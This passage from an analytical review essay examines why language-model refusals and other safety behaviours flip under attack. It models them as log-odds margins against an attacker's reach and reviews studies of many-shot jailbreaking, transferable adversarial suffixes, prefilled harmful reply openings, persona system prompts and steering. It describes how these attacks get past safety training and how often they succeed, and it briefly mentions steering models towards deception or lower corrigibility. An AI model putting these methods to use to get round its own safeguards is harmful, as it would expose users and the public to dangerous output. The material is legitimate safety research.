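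*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports similar results for models with a few million to several billion parameters. As steering increases, the total probability of words related to the chosen concept usually follows an S-shaped curve. The probability of a single word can rise and then fall, even if steering changes every logit at a steady rate, because another word's logit may be rising faster.

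### Each further example adds less

In the formula, the effect of examples on the log-odds grows more slowly than their number. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds, the sixteenth adds 0.13 and the hundredth adds 0.05. If the examples were independent contributions of equal size, each would add the same amount. So the examples don't act independently of one another, even if they act independently of steering. This makes sense if they mostly repeat the same information.

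Bigelow and colleagues included the exponent to account for an earlier finding about long prompts. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, reported that the effect of many examples of harmful behaviour follows a power law. If $P$ is the probability of a particular harmful response after $n$ examples, then on average

$$-\log P = C n^{-\beta} + K,$$

where $C$, $\beta$ and $K$ are constants. They found this pattern in several models, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They also found it on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that these jailbreaks use the model's general ability to learn from examples.

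The power law and the additive formula can't both be exactly right. If $K$ is zero, a power law multiplies $-\log P$ by the same factor each time the number of examples quadruples. With the made-up values above, the additive formula multiplies it by 0.70 between 1 and 4 examples, by 0.33 between 4 and 16, and by 0.03 between 16 and 64. The two formulas could still be hard to tell apart over a limited range of noisy data.

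Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared four kinds of curve. Their own curve is also derived from Bayes' rule, but with every example adding the same amount to the log-odds of one behaviour over another. On seven Llama and Gemma models, its average error as a fraction of the average probability was 0.163, compared with 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for an S-shaped curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore don't claim to have shown that language models follow Bayes' rule, and we also can't tell from the curve's shape whether each example adds an equal amount.

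The two studies agree more clearly about safety training. Anil and colleagues found that it lowered the initial probability of harmful responses but did not reduce the exponent $\beta$, so the models learned from harmful examples as quickly as before. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and reached a similar conclusion. If the log-odds are treated as a sum, the training made the starting value more negative but left the examples' contributions about the same.

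How much protection this gives depends on how the contributions add up. Suppose the odds of a harmful response start at 1 to 99 and each example triples them. The response becomes more likely than not at the fifth example. If training makes the starting odds 100 times lower, this happens at the ninth, so the attacker needs only four more examples. In the earlier case, where later examples add less, the same reduction raises the number needed from 16 to 74. All the models in these two studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer safety training may also affect how quickly models learn from harmful examples.

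### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Adversarial suffixes allow a test with real attacks, because a suffix made for one harmful request sometimes works on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tried to predict when this happens in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025). Using 100 harmful requests, they generated 10,000 suffixes for each of two models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used 100 existing suffixes for each of two larger models, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B.

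They measured three things for each pair of request and suffix:

- Initial refusal: how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix.
- Push: how much the suffix lowers that activation.
- Sideways shift: how far the suffix moves the model's activations in all other directions.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a successful jailbreak as a weighted sum. The sum included the three measures and the product of each pair. If the effects added exactly, the coefficients of these products would be zero.

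| Term | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial refusal | −1.43 | −1.37 | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Push | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Sideways shift | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
| Initial refusal × push | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| Initial refusal × sideways shift | 0.47 | 0.53 | −0.59 | 0.17 |
| Push × sideways shift | −0.60 | −0.31 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Pseudo R² | 0.28 | 0.069 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

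All coefficients are per standard deviation. In Qwen, a suffix whose push is one standard deviation above average has about 12 times an average suffix's odds of success. The main effects mostly have the expected signs. Success is more likely when the initial refusal is weak and the push is large, although the effect of initial refusal in Llama 2 is not statistically significant.

In Qwen, the effects of initial refusal and push nearly add up. If we treat the interaction terms as products of the standardised measures, the predicted success rate for an average pair is about 8%. It rises to 50% if the push is one standard deviation larger, and to 26% if the initial refusal is one standard deviation weaker. With both changes, the regression predicts 78%, while adding the two effects exactly, in log-odds, would give 81%.

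Ball and colleagues call the interaction effects relatively small because none is larger than about 0.6. They are small compared with the effect of push, but some are larger than the effect of the sideways shift, so the effect of the shift depends heavily on what else the suffix does. In Qwen, a larger sideways shift slightly raises the predicted success rate when the push is average, but lowers it when the push is one standard deviation above average.

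Push and initial refusal are also linked by definition, because push is the initial refusal minus the refusal that remains after the suffix. This may explain an odd result in Vicuna, where push had almost no effect when the researchers considered it alone (a coefficient of −0.05) but a large effect when they also accounted for initial refusal. If the model strongly refuses a request at first, a suffix can remove much of that refusal and still leave enough for the model to refuse.

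This link suggests a sharper test. If only the remaining refusal matters, one extra unit of initial refusal should exactly cancel one extra unit of push, so their coefficients should be equal and opposite when both are measured in the same units. We can't check this from the published coefficients, because each is in units of its own measure's standard deviation.

### What the regression leaves unexplained

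The regression's pseudo R² ranges from 0.07 for Vicuna to 0.28 for Qwen. In its usual form, pseudo R² is 0 if the regression does no better than assigning every pair the average success rate, and 1 if it predicts every outcome with certainty. By this measure, the regression removes only 7% to 28% of the uncertainty about which attacks succeed.

A correct regression can still have a low pseudo R². Suppose half of all pairs succeed 10% of the time and the other half succeed 50% of the time, with chance deciding each outcome. A model that had exactly the right probability for every pair would have a pseudo R² of only 0.17. Mistakes by the language model that judged whether each attack had succeeded may also have lowered the value.

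The three measures also leave out much information. The sideways shift is only a distance, so two suffixes can have the same value even if they move the activations in opposite directions and have opposite effects on refusal. All three measures come from one layer, and later layers can add further contributions. These missing terms could be additive, or they could interact in ways a sum can't capture. The unexplained part is therefore not evidence for or against additivity, but it shows that a suffix's effect on the refusal direction is far from enough to predict whether the suffix will work.

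Similarity between requests adds little to the prediction. Including a measure of how similar the new request was to the one the suffix was made for raised the pseudo R² from 0.069 to 0.117 in Vicuna and by less than 0.02 in the other models. The three original measures helped predict which suffixes made for Llama 3.2 would work on Qwen, with a pseudo R² of 0.27. Too few suffixes made for Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to show any clear effects.

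The statistical tests may also overstate how certain the coefficients are. For Qwen and Llama 3.2, the regressions used 800,000 pairs, but these came from at most 100 requests, so the pairs are not independent.

### Do different jailbreaks share the same features?

The strongest evidence against a simple sum comes from comparing many kinds of jailbreak. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open models. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. Some probes were linear, computing a weighted sum of the activations, and others were small neural networks.

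The probes were at least 70% accurate on the kinds of attack in their training data, and over 80% accurate in three of the models. They were much less accurate on other kinds. The linear probes' average accuracy on these ranged from 41% in Qwen to 79% in Ministral, and for one type of non-linear probe it ranged from 51% to 74%. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks use different features of the prompt. In a 2024 version of the paper, Kirch, Field and Casper argued that "universal or linear prompt features alone" can't fully explain jailbreaks.

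The poor results on new kinds of attack are compatible with a sum. Suppose the margin for refusal is $A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are two groups of contributions. If the attacks in the training set lower only $A$, a probe can predict their success from $A$ alone. A probe that does this will fail on a new attack that lowers only $B$, even though the model adds $A$ and $B$.

The probes may also have learned to recognise the attack methods. Success rates vary greatly between methods. In the 2024 version, which studied only Gemma-7B, one method succeeded 83% of the time while the median was 4%. The model's activations also clustered by method. A probe could therefore do well on familiar attacks by identifying the method and predicting its usual result, but this would not help with a new method. Training and testing probes within each method would show how much they depend on this shortcut.

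The evidence for non-linear features is mixed. In the 2024 version, a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, was 93% accurate on familiar kinds of attack, while a non-linear probe was 87% accurate. On new kinds of attack, the linear probe was 64% accurate and the non-linear probe was 59% accurate.

The main evidence for non-linearity comes from using the probes to change the models' behaviour. Without intervention, the five models complied with an average of 21% of a separate set of harmful requests. Changing the activations using a linear probe reduced this to 15%, while using a non-linear probe reduced it to 5%. The best change therefore seems to depend on the model's current activations, whereas a linear probe always gives the same direction. This counts against the idea that one fixed set of weights describes every jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues add that universal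 features may still exist in a form that their probes could not detect.

### Combining weak changes

Weak changes to a prompt don't reliably combine into a strong one. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional Jailbreaking* that most pairs of simple changes worked no better than one of the two alone, though a small fraction reinforced each other. This is inconclusive evidence against additivity. If both changes push towards compliance and their effects add, the pair should do better than either one. But the second change can rewrite the words that made the first effective, so that the final prompt no longer contains both pressures. Success rates also may not show an effect that adds in log-odds, because two changes may bring a model much closer to complying without making it comply. Measuring the log-odds of refusal for every version of the prompt would separate these possibilities.

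## Which safety behaviours should be easiest to flip, and are they?

To predict which refusals will fail, we need to know how far each one is from failing and how far an attacker can move it.

### Margin and reach

Let $m(x)$ be the log-odds that a model behaves safely on input $x$, for example by refusing a harmful request. If the attacker may make any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta$, the largest fall they can cause is

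$$R(x) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\,[\,m(x) - m(x+\delta)\,].$$

We call this the attacker's reach. In any model, the behaviour flips when the reach exceeds the margin. On the additive account, the reach is roughly the sum of the shifts that one change to the input causes in many separate contributions.

Suppose one model refuses a kind of request with log-odds of 4, or 98.2% of the time, and another with log-odds of 8, or 99.97% of the time. In a test of 100 such requests, the first model has a 16% chance of refusing them all and the second a 97% chance, so either could get a perfect score. If an attack then lowers both log-odds by 5, the first model refuses only 27% of the time and the second still refuses 95% of the time.

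The rule gives five predictions:

- Borderline requests flip first, because their margins are small.
- Behaviours that a model settles in its first few tokens flip easily, because an attacker has to change only those tokens.
- Behaviours that rest on a few contributions, or on many with a common cause, flip easily, because one change can remove most of the margin.
- Behaviours that face a lot of opposing context flip easily, because the context has already used up part of the margin.
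- Thin margins also flip the other way, so that a model refuses harmless requests.

### Do the same requests always flip first?

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. One automated attack rewrote each request in up to three steps. Just over half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, and most requests never flipped. We would expect this if a minority of requests were borderline, but also if the first rewrite were the most effective.

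A stricter test compares several attacks on the same requests. If each request had a fixed margin and each attack a fixed strength, the strongest attack would flip every request that the weaker ones flip. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran three versions of an automated attack on 100 requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. At least one version succeeded on 88% of requests, compared with 69% if margins and strengths were fixed and 93% if the successes were unrelated. For Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, at least one version succeeded on 93%, compared with predictions of 75% and 96%.

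Which requests are borderline depends heavily on the attack. Some of this variation may be chance, because another language model writes the attack prompts, and its prompts might flip different requests each time. Repeating one version of the attack several times would show how much is chance.

### The first few tokens

Refusals in many chat models depend on how the reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Supplying the opening of a refusal to the base model, which has had no safety training, cut its rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training had to teach little more than the opening.

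The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

Training can make this tiny by lowering only the first factor. The model then has a large margin at its first token and almost none afterwards. To test for this, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful reply and let the model continue. They also trained a second version on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful continuation.

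| Harmful tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After deeper training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Without supplied tokens, the original model replied harmfully to at most 1.5% of requests. Five tokens therefore raised the log-odds of a harmful reply by almost 4, and the next 35 added only about 0.6. These figures are rough because they average over many requests, but they fit the prediction well. The deeper training also cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes on the same requests from 36.5% to 18.4%, so it helps even when the attacker can write only the prompt.

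Qi and colleagues also tested changing the model's weights instead of its input. Fine-tuning the original model on 100 harmful examples raised attack success from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens' probabilities during fine-tuning, it rose only to 4.6%.

Safety training may stop at the opening because a model learns little from tokens it already predicts well, as Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 1% and a later word 99%, the push on the later word is about 100 times weaker.

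Their proof assumes that the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens. But in the two base models they measured, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5. A probability of exactly 0.5 only halves the push, so the explanation works best if many tokens are nearly certain despite that average. Lyu and colleagues also found that a reply can turn harmful after a long stretch of refusal, so protecting a longer opening is not enough.

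Newer models have the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 supplied tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Models with deeper training refused about 40% of the time after 500 tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, and proposes that the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to comply.

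The model still has the information it needs to refuse. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues inserted the formatting tokens that normally open a reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused over 95% of the time, even deep into a harmful answer. A linear classifier using open models' activations at those tokens identified harmful replies with over 99.5% accuracy. The margin therefore depends on position in the reply as well as the request.

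How easily a safety behaviour flips also depends on the kind of attack. Coalson and Hong's training for redundant refusal directions cut the average success rate of attacks that supply the start of the model's reply from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. In Llama3-8B, the training nearly eliminated ordinary jailbreaks, but attacks that supplied the start of the reply still worked at least 83.5% of the time.

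### Refusing or finishing the sentence

Once a model has begun to comply, its own unfinished sentence is context that opposes refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A disguised request led the model to begin giving instructions for a weapon before it refused.

Several groups of features in the model each raised the probability of particular letters, and these effects added up to produce the disguised word in the output. No feature represented the whole word, so the features that normally detect a harmful request had little to respond to and did not trigger a refusal.

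The model's own text then made the request clear, and its tendency to refuse competed with its tendency to continue the sentence. At one point, it had about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. Slightly later, about 30% of its continuations still avoided the harmful details. Further into the sentence, it nearly always finished the sentence or clause before refusing.

This fits the prediction about opposing context, but the mechanism is not a simple sum. When Anthropic's researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence, the model refused directly if they held its attention patterns fixed, but kept complying if they let attention change. The start of a sentence seems to help refusal by changing what the model attends to, an effect that their map of added contributions leaves out.

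### Declining to answer about unknown names

The same researchers studied a different safety behaviour, admitting ignorance. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. In the second case, the researchers describe the "can't answer" features as outvoting other features that push the model towards naming a sport.

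On this account, the model should make things up most often about names it recognises but has learned little about. In one example that fits, it credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly, the model declined to answer.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Activating the features for unknown names did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. Most effects also required activations well above their normal levels, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. One could test the prediction by ranking several hundred people by how familiar their names are to the model and checking whether false answers are most common for names of intermediate familiarity.

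### Refusals of harmless requests

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a case where the same pressure to finish a sentence favoured refusal. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to detect a bomb, with the word "bomb" spelled out in separate letters. The question is harmless, but the model began to refuse and completed its sentence as if the user had asked how to create a bomb.

The researchers had originally chosen a harmful version of this prompt as a halfway case, expecting the spelling to bring the model closer to complying. Instead, it made refusal more likely than a direct question did. They could not find out why, because much of the relevant activity fell outside the features their tools could describe. This was a small failure of prediction, because they had the model's replies and a plausible theory but still got the direction of the effect wrong.

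If thin margins alone caused models to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, reducing the first error would not have to increase the second. Suppose a harmful request has refusal log-odds of 4 and a similar harmless one has −4. Adding 4 to both gives 8 and 0, so the model refuses the harmless request half the time. Moving them apart instead, to 8 and −8, makes both errors rarer.

Both patterns appear in Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B. The table shows how often the model refused to continue a harmful reply when given its first 500 tokens, and how often it refused XSTest requests, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones.

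| Method | Refuses to continue harmful reply | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Deeper training | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 99.2% | 20.6% |

Deeper training improved safety without increasing refusals of harmless requests, so it seems to help the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Asking the model to check itself seems closer to making it refuse more of both.

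### Few contributions, or many with one cause

Many small contributions protect a refusal only if no single change can remove most of them, but refusals seem to share causes. Anthropic's researchers traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku on 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential and strongly interconnected. Features for particular dangers, which the model probably learns before safety training, feed into more general features for harmful requests. Refusals of very different requests therefore depend on some of the same features.

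Refusal also shares parts with behaviours unrelated to safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B towards sycophancy, short-term rewards or even conciseness made jailbreaks more successful. But none of these studies tested the prediction, because none compared behaviours with equal margins but different numbers of contributions.

Studies of steering show that some behaviours are easier to change than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and scored the results out of 100. Personality traits averaged 90.8 and undesirable tendencies such as deception and sycophancy averaged 71.3, both slightly higher than with a written instruction. Imitations of public figures averaged only 51.4, compared with 89.1 when the model was given a written instruction.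 Intervening on the model's internals can evidently induce the undesirable tendencies easily.

Predicting these differences in advance is harder. Bas and Novak expected steering to work better when the examples used to build the steering vector were further apart, but the correlation was −0.045. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found a better predictor. Across 36 sets of examples, steering worked best when the individual examples all differed in nearly the same direction. The additive account can explain this, since one push then shifts the same contributions every time, but the study was not designed to test that account.

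A behaviour's measured steerability is fairly stable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose the best settings for seven behaviours in four models and then tested them on new questions. The rank correlation between the old and new effects was 0.945, but the effects carried over less evenly to free-form answers.

Comparisons in percentage points can also mislead. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found it much easier to make models less corrigible (less willing to accept correction) than more so, because they were highly corrigible to begin with. If a model gives the corrigible answer 95% of the time, a push of 2 in log-odds raises this to 99%, while an equally strong push in the other direction lowers it to 72%.

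An attacker who can only write prompts may not be able to reproduce the effect of steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) found that text could reproduce almost all of the effect of steering a model to answer in German, but only part of the effect of steering it away from refusal. How easily a behaviour can be steered is therefore a poor measure of how easily an attacker can change it with prompts.

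### One model, several personas

Hidden margins appear most clearly when an ordinary instruction changes how well an attack works. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with system prompts describing five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. Without a jailbreak, the models complied with none of the harmful requests under any personality. Under one attack, Llama-2-7B complied with 2% of 50 requests by default and 58% with the conscientious personality.

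That is a shift of 4.2 in log-odds. If the persona had the same effect without an attack, it could raise compliance from, say, 0.01% to 0.7%. A test of 50 requests would still have about a 71% chance of finding no failures.

But the effect of a persona depends strongly on the attack and the request, unlike the near-additive effects of examples and steering. Two other attacks on the same model had success rates of 4% and 16% by default. Adding the same 4.2 to their log-odds would have raised these to about 74% and 93%, but with the conscientious persona they were 2% and 16%. On two other sets of requests, the first attack never succeeded against this model with any persona.

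Park and colleagues also looked for a cause inside Llama-2-13B. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether each attack would succeed, and used the classifier's weights as an axis related to refusal. Each persona's average position on this axis correlated with its attack success rate at 0.983 in a middle layer, although the main text gives 0.94.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value matches a correlation over only five points. The researchers also fitted the axis to the outcomes of the same attacks, so we should expect it to separate personas with many successes from those with few. When they applied it to 15 role prompts shared online, the correlation fell to 0.61, which accounts for about 37% of the variation. The axis is still useful for predicting results for new prompts, but the researchers don't claim that moving along it causes the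 jailbreaks.

### Harm categories in current models

If some kinds of harm inherently had thinner margins, the same categories should be weak in every model. Franco's results for the rewriting attack allow a rough check of this. A panel of five models from different companies judged each apparent success, and at least four had to agree.

| Kind of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
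| Ethical and social | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Crime and economic harm | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Information and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Offensive content | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| Intellectual property | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Advice and manipulation | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
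| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |

The ranking of the categories changes from model to model. The rank correlation is 0.28 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, 0.19 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, and 0.58 between the two Fable models. With only ten categories, even 0.58 could be chance. Child safety is the weakest category in two of the models but one of the stronger ones in the third. What a developer has trained for probably matters more than the kind of harm, and the additive account would not have predicted this.

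A model can refuse often without being hard to break. Fable 5 answered only 56% of the attack prompts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91% and Fable 5.1 answered 76%. Among answered prompts, the rewriting attack succeeded at similar rates across the three models, but the success rate of a single persuasive rewording differed between them.

| Attack, among answered prompts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
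|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

If each model had one typical margin and each attack had one strength, the gap in log-odds between persuasion and repeated rewriting would be about the same in every model. The gap is 1.3 for Opus 4.8, 2.7 for Fable 5 and 0.3 for Fable 5.1. Averaging over thousands of different requests can distort the gap, and Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Still, the large difference between 2.7 and 0.3 suggests that the two attacks act on different contributions.

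Attacks that disguise a request with codes or fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In these models, safety training seems to have closed many of the gaps that once kept requests from triggering a refusal.

### A fair advance test

The margin rule is easy to fit to any result afterwards. If a behaviour flips, we can say that its margin was small or the attacker's reach was large, and nobody could show otherwise without measuring these separately. The prediction about few contributions is especially easy to fit, because many weak terms can help or hinder an attacker depending on how the attacker's change is limited. Anyone using the account has to state that limit before seeing the results.

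A fair test would measure margin and reach before any real attack:

1. Choose several safety behaviours, such as refusing, admitting ignorance and resisting flattery, with a few hundred requests for each.
2. Calculate the log-odds of the safe behaviour for every request from the model's logits, both at the start of the reply and partway through an unsafe one. Counting replies is not enough, because a model with log-odds of 8 fails only about once in 3,000 attempts.
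3. Estimate the reach from ordinary changes to the prompt, such as new personas, examples and rewordings, and record how many contributions each change shifts.
4. Publish a ranking of the requests and behaviours, based on margin and reach.
5. Have a separate team attack the model with methods that played no part in the estimates, using the same budget for every behaviour and repeating each attack several times.

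The ranking should then beat simpler guesses based on ordinary refusal rates, the category of harm or the margin alone. That would support the rule, but supporting the additive account would also require the sum of the separately measured shifts to predict the reach better than the largest single shift does. Otherwise, the many weak contributions would add nothing to the prediction.
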